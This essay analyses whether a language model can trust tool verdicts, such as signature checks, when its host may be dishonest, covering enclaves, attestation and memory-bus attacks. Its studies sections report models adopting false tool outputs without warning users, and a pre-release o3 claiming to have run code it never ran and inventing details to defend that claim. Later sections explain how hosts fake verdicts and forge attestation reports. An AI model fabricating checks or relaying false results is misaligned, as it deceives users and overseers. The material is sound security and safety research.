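Interactive proofs allow the other party, called the *prover*, to remember everything and adapt its lies to each question, rather than assuming it is a fixed program. In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed in *Delegating Computation* how an ordinary computer can prove the result of a large calculation to a much weaker one.

Their protocol treats the calculation as a stack of layers and encodes the numbers in each layer as a polynomial. The prover starts with a claim about the output. In each round the checker picks a random point, and the prover's answers turn the claim about one layer into a claim about the layer below. The final claim is only about the input, which the checker can evaluate alone. Two different polynomials of degree at most $D$ agree at no more than $D$ points, so with $2^{255}$ points to choose from,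 a false polynomial will almost certainly disagree with the true one at the chosen point. But a prover who knows the point in advance can construct a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at that point.

The checker's work grows with the length of the input and the number of layers, but hardly at all with the width of each layer, so the protocol greatly reduces the work of checking wide, shallow calculations. An Ed25519 check is deep and narrow. With the formulas in RFC 8032, doubling a point takes two layers of four multiplications each, so 250 doublings form 500 layers. By a rough count, the checker would need at least eight multiplications per layer, twice as many as doing the doublings directly. The compact proofs that some blockchains use don't help either, since checking one generally takes a computer longer than checking an Ed25519 signature.

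A humbler method, a relative of the schoolroom trick of casting out nines, works better here. The tool writes out each of the 3,000 multiplications as

$$ab = c + tp,$$

where $c$ is the result modulo $p$ and $t$ is the quotient. The model then picks a secret six-digit prime $q$ and checks each line using only the remainders on division by $q$. There are 68,906 six-digit primes, and at most 30 of them can divide the error in a false line, so such a line gets past a random $q$ less than once in 2,000 times. But the model still has to reduce $c$ and $t$ on every line, which means working through about 460,000 digits. For even odds of finishing without a slip, it could afford one mistake in about 660,000 digits. The hash would again need separate treatment.

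A dishonest host could defeat the method even if the model's arithmetic were perfect. If the host knows $q$, it can choose $t$ so that any $c$ passes the test. In these protocols, the checker's random numbers must stay secret until the prover has committed to an answer. A model can't keep them secret from its host, because the host supplies the randomness for its sampling and can rewind the conversation to answer again.

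An outside tool supplier with no access to the host could not see the randomness. But an honest host could guard against such a supplier much more easily by running a second verifier itself.

### Functions simple enough to compute by hand

If the arithmetic is too long, a simpler function might do. Blum and Santosh Vempala have studied functions that people can compute in their heads to turn a website's name into a password. In one scheme that Blum has presented, the user memorises a random digit $f(a)$ for each letter $a$ of the alphabet and a random reordering $g$ of the ten digits. For a word with letters $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the password's digits are

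$$b_1 = g(f(a_1) + f(a_n)), \qquad b_i = g(b_{i-1} + f(a_i)) \quad \text{for } i > 1,$$

with all sums modulo 10. A ten-letter word takes ten additions and some table lookups, which a language model can write out with little risk of error.

The scheme gives up security. The secret amounts to about 108 bits, and each digit of a password reveals up to 3.3 of them, so about 33 published digits contain enough information, in principle, to determine the whole secret. Blum and Vempala therefore measure security by how many passwords an attacker has to see before he can predict others. An Ed25519 signer can publish any number of signatures without this problem.

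A time service could use such a function to attach a short code to each date. The model would need the same secret as the service to check the code, and anyone with the secret can also produce codes. The host has the model, so it could ask the model to compute the code for a false date, then rewind the conversation and present the result as the service's. A public-key signature avoids this because the key that checks signatures can't create them, but no known public-key scheme combines serious security with arithmetic this easy.

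Recognising a memorised string takes no arithmetic. Forethought's draft honesty policy has companies train their models to tell the official tags from near copies, such as those with different spacing or capitalisation. The company might also give the tags a dedicated token. Checking a secret string against its hash is harder, and the draft only refers readers to Alek Westover's discussion of that problem.

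### How often models accept false results

Checking helps only if a model doubts the tool enough to check. An early experiment, *Tools Fail* (2024), gave language models a broken calculator and 300 short equations. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25. People often catch such errors because they have a rough idea of the answer. According to Kraishan's summary in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), the models often accepted the wrong results, though a short warning in the prompt improved detection. Errors in a signature check are harder to catch, since nobody has a rough idea whether 64 bytes are a valid signature.

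Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 newer models with web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. The code experiment comes closest to a signature check. The researchers multiplied or divided the correct outputs for 300 arithmetic problems by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half the cases. The *adoption rate* is the share of runs in which the model gave the false number as its final answer. The *override rate* is the same share among problems the model usually solved without a tool.

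| Model | Accuracy without a tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 93.6% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.3% | 58.0% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 93.0% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| Average of all 14 | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The four models in the table are about equally good at the arithmetic, so skill doesn't explain why some accept false results ten times as often as others. gpt-oss-120b, the model that struggled with MD5, replaced a correct answer with a false one in more than half the cases. Even when the errors were much larger, with factors from about 2 to 101, the 14 models adopted 24.5% of the false numbers on average.

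Rates were higher with web search, where the models adopted 68.0% of plausible false answers. They adopted them more often when the question concerned a fact that changes quickly, and the date is an extreme case. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted about half of the false answers.

Models also treat a result differently when it arrives as a tool's output. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same false code results in several ways. The models adopted 40.2% of them after a tool call, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the numbers and 3.8% when the numbers appeared under a heading for background information. The conditions differed in whether the model could call a tool again, so labeling the results as tool output may not explain the whole gap. The finding is still a concern for signature checks because the host's software writes the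 markers that make a passage look like a tool's output.

Kraishan's experiment compared silent tool errors with reported ones. Six models worked through tasks such as booking travel or managing files while a program disrupted one tool call. When the tool reported an error, the models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible wrong value, they did so in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which nothing had gone wrong, so the wrong values raised the rate by only 32 percentage points. Another language model judged whether the agents had noticed a problem, and it agreed with a human on 86% of a sample, so these figures may contain some error. A false "valid" from a signature check is a silent error, because it arrives in the expected format without an error message.

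One false result can also affect what the model does later. AIM Intelligence's *Tool-Mediated Belief Injection* describes conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted invented search results and drew increasingly extreme conclusions from them over several turns. The company sells AI security services and gives no success rates, so its examples show only that the effect can occur.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

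A model may notice that something is wrong and still pass on the false result. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in arithmetic runs where the models adopted a false number. The models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs, and wrote down the correct value in 73% and 64%. Across all models, only 4.2% of final answers that adopted a false search or code result included a warning to the user.

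The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity just after the first tool result. In three models, the classifiers separated correct from corrupted results almost perfectly. This does not show that a classifier could detect a false signature check. A model can estimate a sum, and a corrupted number conflicts with that estimate, but it has no such estimate for a signature. If the host exactly reproduces the text of an honest check, the model's internal activity will be the same as for a real one.

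Telling a model to be careful has had mixed results. Kraishan added a line to the prompt asking the agent to check each result, but detection did not change. Yang and colleagues asked six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, which lowered adoption of false code results from 40.2% to 30.4%. They also trained three of the models, which helped less. In web search, the best training method reduced adoption of false results by at most 4.7 points, and the model that improved most also became slightly less accurate when given correct results.

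Forcing the model to reconsider worked much better in a 2026 paper by Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi. *When Tools Lie* tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31 mathematics problems with one false tool result in each. Without a review step, Haiku answered 21 of 29 affected problems correctly and Sonnet 22 of 27. When the software made the models reconsider before submitting an answer, they got every graded problem right. An optional reviewer helped little, because the models called it in only 7 of 54 trials.

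This success would probably not carry over to a signature check. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi point out that the problems were easy enough to solve without a tool. The tool also returned a false value only once, so in 11 of the 55 trials with a forced review, the model repeated its call and received the true value. A model that reconsiders a "valid" result can't do the signature calculation itself, and a verifier that keeps returning false results will give the same answer again.

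A check helps only if it uses evidence that the same fault hasn't corrupted. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), which tests data-analysis agents, therefore keeps separate counts of agents that accept a false result after checking it and agents that never check.

Making a model more suspicious doesn't replace such evidence. When Yang and colleagues told models to compare search results with their own knowledge, adoption of false results fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. In those tasks, a model could at least sometimes tell false results from correct ones. Because it can't tell a faked verdict from a real one, a more suspicious model would doubt honest and dishonest hosts equally.

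### Checks that never ran

A model can also report a check that no tool performed. In 2025 the research organisation Transluce studied a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 and found that it often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation it said it had done a calculation on a laptop outside the chat. When users questioned such a claim, it tended to make up more details to defend it.

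Sethi and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, measured a related fault in models that did have tools. Every tool call in their 1,024 test items returned something unusable. They counted a response as dishonest if the model stated a value that the tool's output couldn't support, or invented a rule or limitation as a reason not to answer. With a system prompt like those of deployed products, 14.1% of all responses were dishonest. No responses were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but up to 45.3% were when it reported "ok" and returned a blanked-out, outdated, empty or otherwise useless value.

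Developers can reduce this risk by having the verifier return an explicit error whenever it can't complete a check. The model may also say "I verified the signature" without having called the verifier, so users should look for the tool call in the host's log. The log is reliable evidence of whether the verifier ran only if the host is honest, since a dishonest host can fake both the log entry and the verdict.

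## What does an attested enclave prove, and who can check the proof?

One way to protect a verifier from a dishonest host is to run it in an *enclave*, also called a trusted execution environment. This is an area of a machine that the hardware isolates from the rest, including the operating system and the machine's operators. An enclave can hold a single program or a *confidential virtual machine* with its own operating system. The host can start and stop the verifier but should not be able to read its data or change its code, provided the isolation withstands an owner who attaches probes to the hardware.

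The hardware isolates any program the host loads into the enclave, even a verifier that always returns "valid", so isolation doesn't show which program is inside. *Attestation* adds a report that identifies the code in the enclave and is signed with a key held in the hardware.

### From loading the code to checking the report

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023; RFC 9334) gives the standard names for the parties. The *attester* produces evidence about itself, a *verifier* appraises that evidence, and the *relying party* acts on the result. One computer can be both verifier and relying party. The RFC's verifier appears below as the *attestation verifier*, to distinguish it from the program that checks the signature on the date.

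Suppose an auditor outside the host company wants to know which program checks dates for the restarted model. The auditor is the relying party, and the auditor's laptop is the attestation verifier.

1. The host loads the program into an enclave. Before the program starts, the hardware hashes its code and configuration. The result is the *measurement*.
2. The auditor picks a nonce and sends it to the enclave.
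3. The enclave hands the nonce to the hardware, which signs the measurement and the nonce together.
4. The laptop checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates from the signing key up to the manufacturer's root key. It also compares the nonce with the one the auditor sent and the measurement with an expected value.

The auditor can get the expected value by compiling the published source code and hashing the result. A match shows that the enclave runs this code, but not that the code is correct. Intel lists much the same checks for its confidential virtual machines and adds a check that the processor's trusted components are at an acceptable version.

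Each manufacturer has its own report format and signature. Intel's system for confidential virtual machines is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia offers a confidential mode on its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of a language model's arithmetic.

| Hardware | Signature on the report |
|---|---|
| Intel TDX | ECDSA on the curve P-256 |
| AMD SEV-SNP | ECDSA on the curve P-384, with the hash SHA-384 |
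| Nvidia H100 GPU | Apparently ECDSA on P-384, with SHA-384 |

ECDSA is an older signature scheme that, like Ed25519, works with points on a curve. The first entry comes from Intel's manual for its quoting library, and the second from Google's *abi.go*, a file in a library for AMD's reports. The third is based on NVIDIA (2025), which specifies SHA-384 and P-384 for attesting its network devices. NVIDIA's GPUs appear to use the same pair.

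AMD's firmware signs attestation reports either with a key derived from secrets unique to the chip or with one that AMD's key service issued, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*. The attester is specialised hardware that runs only firmware signed by AMD, according to IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024). An auditor who accepts an AMD report therefore trusts AMD both to protect the signing key and to measure correctly.

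### What the measurement covers

A measurement covers only what the hardware or already measured software has hashed. Birkholz and colleagues describe a chain in which read-only code measures the program that starts the machine, and that program measures the operating system before handing over control. The chain can extend to a language model if software that has already been measured hashes the weights before loading them.

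GPU attestation alone doesn't prove which language model is running. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia's confidential mode, introduced with its Hopper generation of chips, extended protection beyond the main processor. In the Nvidia forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer explains that the relying party checks measurements of the GPU's driver and firmware. Two GPUs with the same driver and firmware would pass the same check even if they were running different language models. Intel recommends attesting the GPU together with the enclave on the main processor, because the GPU's security depends on that enclave.

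The report must also be tied to a particular answer. Otherwise a host could run an honest verifier in an enclave, collect its report, and show the auditor a "valid" result from a different program. Usually, the enclave prevents this by hashing its output together with the nonce and including the hash in the signed data.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested this with a record of an AI agent's actions and an emulated security chip. The checking program accepted a fresh report on the expected state. It detected a change to the measurement that represented the model and the replay of an old report against a new nonce, and it rejected a forged record attached to a genuine report. The experiment shows that the protocol works as designed, but it doesn't test the security of real hardware, and it used a placeholder hash instead of a real model.

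Even a complete measurement reveals little about behaviour. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that this kind of credential shows that a trusted process is running but doesn't guarantee what it will do next. That leaves little uncertainty about a signature verifier, because the program is short and does one thing, but a lot about a language model.

### A signed report about a signed statement

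The auditor needed a laptop for step 4. To check the report itself, the model would face the same problem as with the signed date, but with more computation. P-384 uses numbers of up to 116 decimal digits. By the method used earlier for Ed25519, one ECDSA check on this curve takes roughly 5,000 multiplications, or about 67 million single-digit products, nearly four times as many as for Ed25519. The signature covers 672 of the 1,184 bytes in an AMD report, and hashing those bytes takes 480 rounds instead of 160. The model would also have to check a signature for each certificate between the chip's key and AMD's root key.

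A tool could check the attestation report and return "genuine", but that result would enter the model's context through the host's software, just like the "valid" result it was supposed to support. A host that can fake the "valid" result could therefore fake the "genuine" one too.

Using an attestation service still leaves a signature to check, because the service signs its result. Intel's Trust Authority, for example, appraises a report and returns a token, which Intel says is signed with PS384, a form of RSA. With a 3,072-bit key and the usual exponent of 65,537, checking an RSA signature takes only 17 multiplications, but the numbers have 925 digits each, so the total is still about 14.5 million single-digit products. If the customer asks for GPU attestation, Trust Authority sends the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service, checks the token that comes back, and copies its contents into Intel's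 own token. Certificates also need checking for revocation, and the replies to those checks are signed too. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* includes fields for whether the reply about a certificate's status has a valid signature and whether it contains the right nonce.

Birkholz and colleagues write that a relying party can ask its attestation verifier to attest itself before trusting it, but the relying party then has to appraise that evidence on its own. The chain of trust ends at a *trust anchor*, typically a public key that the relying party stores securely. A model has something like this store, because a developer can train a public key into the weights, but it has no protected place to do the arithmetic with that key.

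The RFC also describes two routes for the evidence. In the *passport model*, the attester gets a result from the attestation verifier and shows it to the relying party, as a traveller shows a passport. In the *background-check model*, the relying party forwards the evidence to the attestation verifier and gets the result directly. A language model has no direct connection to anyone, so when it is the relying party, its request and the reply both pass through the host. It therefore loses the apparent advantage of the second route, which is that the host never has to handle the result.

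Engineers expect many relying parties to be too simple to appraise the evidence. A draft listed in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* calls it "unrealistic" to expect all of them to do this and assigns the work to an attestation verifier. A simple device can still check one signature on the verifier's result or maintain an encrypted connection to the service that sent it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute leaves the check to the user's own phone or computer. These designs assume that the relying party has a processor the attester doesn't control, and the model has no such processor.

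### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

*Succinct proofs* could remove the need to trust the hardware. A prover runs a program and produces a short string which shows that the program gave a certain output. The string may be only a few hundred bytes long even if the program ran for hours. The best-known family is zk-SNARKs. The "zk" stands for zero knowledge, which means the proof can hide some of the program's inputs. Sokolov mentions them as a complement to attestation, since they prove something about a computation, while attestation proves something about a platform.

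With a succinct proof that a certain verifier accepted the signed date, the auditor doesn't have to trust AMD, Intel or the host, only the mathematics and, for some schemes, an initial setup. The auditor could get the same assurance by checking the Ed25519 signature on the laptop, so succinct proofs are useful mainly when the computation is long or part of its input is secret.

The model would still have to check the proof. In one widely used scheme, this takes several *pairings*, operations on curve points that take much more computation than those in a signature check. The blockchain Ethereum sets fees that are meant to reflect computing time, and the schedule it adopted in 2019 charged 181,000 units for the four pairings in a typical proof and 3,000 for checking an ordinary signature. Other schemes avoid pairings, but their proofs are much longer and require many hash computations.

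The interactive proofs described earlier come closest to being simple enough for a model to check by reading, but they fail against a host that supplies the model's random numbers.

### Three places for the boundary

Even if the model can't check a report, attestation can still help people outside and may change the model's situation. Both effects depend on what the enclave contains.

| What runs in the enclave | What an outside person can confirm | What the host can still do to the model |
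|---|---|---|
| The verifier only | This verifier gave this verdict on this statement | Change the verdict before it enters the context |
| Verifier, serving software and model | The measured software passes verdicts to this model unchanged | Run another copy of the model elsewhere and fake the verdict |
| The same, with encrypted weights whose key goes only to approved enclaves | The copy they are talking to runs in an approved enclave | The same, if it has or can get an unencrypted copy |

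If only the verifier runs in an enclave, the shared final step still happens outside it, so the model is no better off than before. The outside person also gains little, because anyone who can check an attestation report can check an Ed25519 signature directly.

An honest host gains the most from attestation. If an outside supplier runs the verification tool in an enclave, the host can check the enclave's report on its own computers before it passes on each verdict. A hacked or dishonest supplier would then have to break the enclave to get a false "valid" past the host. The model benefits even if it has no information about the enclave, but only because the host is honest.

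### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system that puts more of the software into the enclave but leaves the language model outside. The system is meant to let people who chat with somebody else's AI agent confirm that it uses a *guardrail*, a program that screens an agent's inputs and outputs. The agent's operator may claim to use one but skip it to save money.

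The operator loads a public wrapper program, which contains the guardrail, into an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The hardware measures the wrapper, and the operator then adds the private parts of the agent, such as its instructions. All of the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs pass through the wrapper. For a question $x$ and a response $r$, the wrapper asks for a report containing the measurement and the value

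$$d = \text{Hash}(x, r).$$

The user checks Amazon's signature, compares the measurement with that of the public code, and recomputes $d$. This lets the user confirm which guardrail ran without seeing the operator's instructions, but the user has to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the keys.

Jin and colleagues tested the checks by changing a line of the guardrail (10 trials), a byte of the report (100 trials) and the response shown to the user (100 trials). The checks detected every change. Hashes and signatures are designed to detect such changes, so the result mostly confirms that the software has no obvious bugs.

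The slowdown was between 25% and 38% for the four timed tasks. The paper gives an average of 34%, although the mean of the four figures is 30%. Producing a report added about 98 milliseconds. The enclave also needed a machine that cost 18.5 times as much per hour, mainly because everything inside has to fit into memory, but this was still only 19 cents an hour. Checking a report took the user's computer 5 milliseconds.

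If a signature verifier replaced the guardrail, the system would show a user that an honest verifier had checked the date and that the wrapper had written the true verdict into its request to the model. The request then leaves the enclave. The agent in the experiments used GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's interface, and the content guardrail, Llama Guard 3, ran behind OpenRouter, an intermediary that can read and change what passes through it. The wrapper can check that it is connected to the right service, but the measurement doesn't cover what happens there. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust these services.

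They also warn that their proof does not prove safety. Llama Guard 3 recognised only 54% of unsafe content in their tests, and an operator who knows the public guardrail can look for ways around it. If the wrapper lets the agent run arbitrary commands in the enclave, the agent can bypass the guardrail.

In one part of the demonstration, the agent can request a report through a tool call, and the report enters its context as the tool's output. In a sample conversation, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token. The agent advises against it and adds the line "tee_verified: true", along with the measurement and a hash. The language model can't check Amazon's signature, so this line is no more reliable than any other text it writes. The agent therefore tells the user how to do the check and offers the full report. The wrapper appends the report directly so that the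 model doesn't have to copy thousands of characters. In this version the signed data leave out the question $x$, so the report shows that the agent gave this response but not what it was responding to.

### One boundary around the model and its tools

If the model, the serving software and the verifier all run inside one measured boundary, so does the shared final step. In the running example, the enclave's software requests the date from the time service, checks the signature and writes the verdict into the context. The host can block the connection but can't change the verdict.

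The enclave also makes two other attacks harder. The serving software can draw its random numbers from the processor inside the enclave, so the host no longer chooses the model's nonce. The software can also keep the conversation in protected memory, so the host can't restore an earlier point in it and try again. The host can still start a new copy from the beginning, but that copy will draw different numbers.

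The host can still pause the enclave. If it does so just after the model has read the date and resumes the enclave a month later, the date in the context is genuine but a month old. The software would have to query the time service again at regular intervals.

In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) present Omega, the most complete published design of this kind, built for AMD processors and Nvidia's H100 GPU. They assume that an attacker controls the cloud provider's software, including the network and the scheduling of programs. Many agents share one confidential virtual machine with three privilege levels. A small monitor at the top level records the measurements, the software that manages the agents and GPU runs at the middle level, and the agents and the language model run at the lowest.

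Before sending anything confidential, the user sends a nonce. The system answers with an AMD report whose signed data include the nonce, a hash of the GPU's own report and a hash of a fresh public key. The user checks both reports and uses the public key to agree on an encryption key with the enclave, so later messages go directly into it. Each result comes with another report covering the input, the result, the rules the agent had to follow, the agent's code, the language model and its *LoRA adapters*, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. If somebody swaps or retrains the model, its measurement changes, so the user can notice.

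Omega also protects an agent's long-term memory from rollback. It stores each encrypted entry outside the enclave with a value from a counter that only goes up. If the host restores an older copy of the memory, Omega detects it because the counter values no longer match.

On average, Omega took 7% longer per step than agents in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than agents in containers, a lighter form of isolation. It was 5% to 20% faster than giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine. These figures exclude measurement, which took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the language model and 1.6 for the agent, though the system can store and reuse most of these results. Bodea and colleagues also used an automated prover to show that a user who accepts a report has a result from a genuine Omega system, assuming that the hardware's attestation works and that the connection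 to the store of models and agents is secure.

Bodea and colleagues tested the Omega prototype without two of the design's protections, the separation between privilege levels and the measured start-up on which the chain of trust depends. They estimate that adding the separation would increase running times by at most 0.03%. Omega does not defend against physical attacks, attacks that infer secrets from timing or similar traces, or a host that refuses to run it. The trusted system also excludes tools outside the machine, so a signature verifier would have to run inside the machine to be trusted.

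A design like this addresses most of an outsider's worries about a dishonest host. Sokolov's caution that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it" still applies, because the outsider must now trust AMD, Nvidia and whoever supplies the expected measurements instead of the host.

The attestation report gives the model no evidence of where it is running. A host can run the same weights on an ordinary server and write into the context that they are running on Omega, with a genuine report copied from a real Omega system. As with a faked verdict, the model cannot tell the difference. An outside auditor could check the report and send the model a confirmation, but the host of an ordinary server could forge that message too.

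### Weights that only an approved enclave can decrypt

The copying attack works because the host has the weights. The developer could instead encrypt them and give the host only the encrypted file. Birkholz and colleagues describe this arrangement as a way for manufacturers to protect the models in devices they sell, including from the devices' owners. The relying party is the manufacturer's server, which holds the decryption key.

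For a model in the cloud, the host would start the approved software in an enclave. The software would create a key pair and request a hardware report containing the server's nonce and a hash of the new public key. The server would check the report against its list of approved measurements. It would then encrypt the decryption key with the enclave's public key and send it, so that only the enclave could recover the key and decrypt the weights.

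This changes who does the arithmetic. The server checks the report before the model exists in usable form on that machine, so the model needs no tool, no random numbers and no curve arithmetic. It could reason like this:

1. My weights exist in decrypted form only in approved enclaves.
2. My weights are producing this text, so they are decrypted here.
3. I am therefore running in an approved enclave.
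4. Software in approved enclaves doesn't fake verdicts, so I can believe this "valid".

The reasoning avoids the regress because it doesn't depend on anything the model reads about its current situation. Someone without the decrypted weights, such as a host that has only the encrypted file, can't run the model.

Everything then depends on the first step, which attestation can't establish. A report can show that one copy of the model runs in an enclave, but it can't rule out other copies running elsewhere.

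### Unencrypted copies

Weights start out unencrypted unless the developer also trains the model inside enclaves. Training produces many intermediate versions and backups, and researchers need copies for evaluation and further training. Any of these can leak. Otsuka and colleagues list copying among the basic problems of AI identity because the same weights can run in many places at once. Nobody can enforce that an instance is unique without binding it to particular hardware. With an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b, or the Llama model in most of Omega's performance tests, the first step is false because anyone can download the weights.

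A small number of unencrypted copies can matter a great deal. Suppose a model reads a signed date with the verdict "valid" 10,000 times in approved enclaves, and the date is always genuine. It also does so 1,000 times on the developer's unencrypted test machines, where half the dates are false and the host fakes the verdict. If the model knows these numbers and nothing else about where it is, the chance that the date is false is

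$$\frac{500}{10{,}000 + 1{,}000} \approx 4.5\%.$$

If a thief runs a stolen copy 100,000 times with a false date, the chance rises to 100,500 in 111,000, or about 91%. One leaked file is enough, since the thief can run it as often as the hardware allows.

The verdict does not affect these calculations because it is "valid" every time. Key release helps the model by reducing the opportunities anyone has to deceive it. The effect could be large for a developer that guards its weights well, as many companies already try to do for commercial reasons. It is smallest in safety tests, because the company is entitled to run them on its own unencrypted copies. These tests are also when a respectable company is most likely to show a model a false date.

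A developer could promise to run even its tests in approved enclaves. But then the list of approved software would have to include test software that writes false statements into the context, so the fourth step would fail instead of the first.

### A developer who can retrain the model

A model can learn about the key-release policy only from its context or its training. The host may have made up the policy in the context, and the developer chose the training data. A developer could train a model to be certain that its weights are always encrypted, then run it unencrypted. The model would be just as certain as if they were encrypted, because its certainty comes from the weights, which are the same in both cases. A thief with an unencrypted copy wouldn't need to retrain it, since the copy already contains whatever the developer taught it about encryption.

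The developer usually controls the key server too, so it can approve any software, including a verifier that misreports one particular date. Giving the server to an independent organisation would prevent this for the encrypted copies, but the developer would still have the original weights.

Outsiders such as customers have some protection that the model lacks. If a system like Omega hashes the weights, customers can see that the model they use today differs from last month's. They can't tell from the hash whether the developer fixed a fault or trained the model to accept every verdict, so they would need a separate explanation of the change.

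A model can't even compare the measurement of its weights with a memorised one, because teaching it the hash would change the weights and therefore the hash. It could memorise the measurement of the serving software, which doesn't include the weights, but any software update would make that value obsolete. Memorising the developer's public key would be more practical, since the developer could sign each new approved measurement, but the model would again have to check a signature.

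## Do enclaves hold against the party that owns the hardware?

Attestation gives little assurance if the host can get into the enclave. A host that owns its servers can open them, attach equipment to the circuit boards and leave it there for months. Manufacturers designed commercial enclaves mainly to resist malicious software, such as an operating system that an attacker controls, and they exclude many physical attacks from their guarantees. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four such attacks, using equipment costing about $50 to $1,000.

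### What the manufacturers promise

A processor keeps most of an enclave's data in separate memory modules and encrypts the data before sending them over the *memory bus*, the wires that connect it to the modules. Memory encryption can provide up to three protections. *Confidentiality* prevents someone who taps the wires from reading the data, *integrity* lets the processor detect altered data, and *freshness* lets it detect when someone substitutes an older copy. Without freshness, an attacker can replay old encrypted data, which still decrypt correctly, just as an attacker can replay a signed date that has no nonce.

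Intel's enclaves in personal computers once had stronger memory encryption than its servers have today. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, explain that the move to servers raised the amount of memory Intel could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte but removed integrity and replay protection. Server encryption is also *deterministic*, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Somebody watching the memory bus can't read the data directly but can see when a value recurs, which for some programs is enough to work out a secret key. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the PC version resisted such attacks because its encryption varied with every write.

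The manufacturers disclose these limits. Intel says its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access, and no integrity or replay protection. AMD says SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks. But in an older white paper about a more basic memory-encryption feature, AMD promised "strong protection" against snooping on the memory interface, so a customer who read it could easily expect more from SEV-SNP than AMD now promises.

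Chuang and colleagues point out that manufacturers rely on the data centre's operator for physical security, while many customers use enclaves because they don't want to trust the operator. An auditor who wants to protect a model from its host is in the same position as those customers.

### Four attacks on the memory bus

Each attack uses an *interposer*, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which a dishonest host already has. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory, and SGX is Intel's older enclave system, which protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines.

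| Attack | Hardware affected | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained | Manufacturers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | $50 | Contents of SGX memory, false AMD attestation | Out of scope. Intel suggests its integrity mode |
| WireTap, October 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key | Out of scope |
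| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | The Intel key that certifies attestation keys, and signing keys from a program on AMD | Out of scope |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | $159 in parts | False TDX measurements, contents of a TDX machine's memory | Out of scope |

The Battering RAM interposer passes the server's start-up checks by behaving normally, then redirects memory accesses to places the attacker controls. SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* reports that it broke AMD's attestation even on fully patched machines. AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it would release no mitigations.

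WireTap only reads traffic on the bus. The researchers needed 45 minutes to extract a machine's attestation key, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Intel declined to list the attack in the public register of vulnerabilities.

TEE.fail, a follow-up to WireTap by the same team, attacked DDR5 memory. Earlier work had estimated that such a setup would cost around $170,000. The Intel machine they attacked had the status "UpToDate", so a relying party would have considered it fully trustworthy. Using that machine's key, the team passed attestation for several real systems, including a web interface to a language model that ran with no enclave protection. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. AMD again said it would not provide mitigations (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory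 Bus Interposition*, 2025), and Intel kept its earlier position (*TEE.fail*, 2025).

The DDRop attack makes writes to memory disappear, so the processor keeps reading the old contents. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used it on Intel TDX to switch someone else's confidential virtual machine into a debugging mode and copy its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They then restored the original data, and the victim's machine kept running with its attestation status unchanged. In a second experiment, they started their own machine, running software of their choice, and replaced its measurement with that of a legitimate program, so the hardware signed a valid report that misidentified the software. AMD's system was less affected, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

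### What one stolen key allows

Intel certifies a key for each processor, and this certification key is used to certify the key that signs attestation reports. Anyone who extracts the certification key can create a new report-signing key and use it on any computer to produce reports with any measurement and a valid signature. The TEE.fail researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they could "provide you with incorrect output, while still faking a successfully completed attestation process".

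In the running example, a host with a stolen key writes a false date into the model's context, followed by "valid", without running any verifier. The host then uses the key to sign an attestation report containing the approved verifier's measurement, the auditor's nonce and a hash of the false verdict. When the auditor checks the report on a laptop, the signatures are correct, the certificates lead back to Intel's root key, the nonce is fresh and the measurement matches the expected one.

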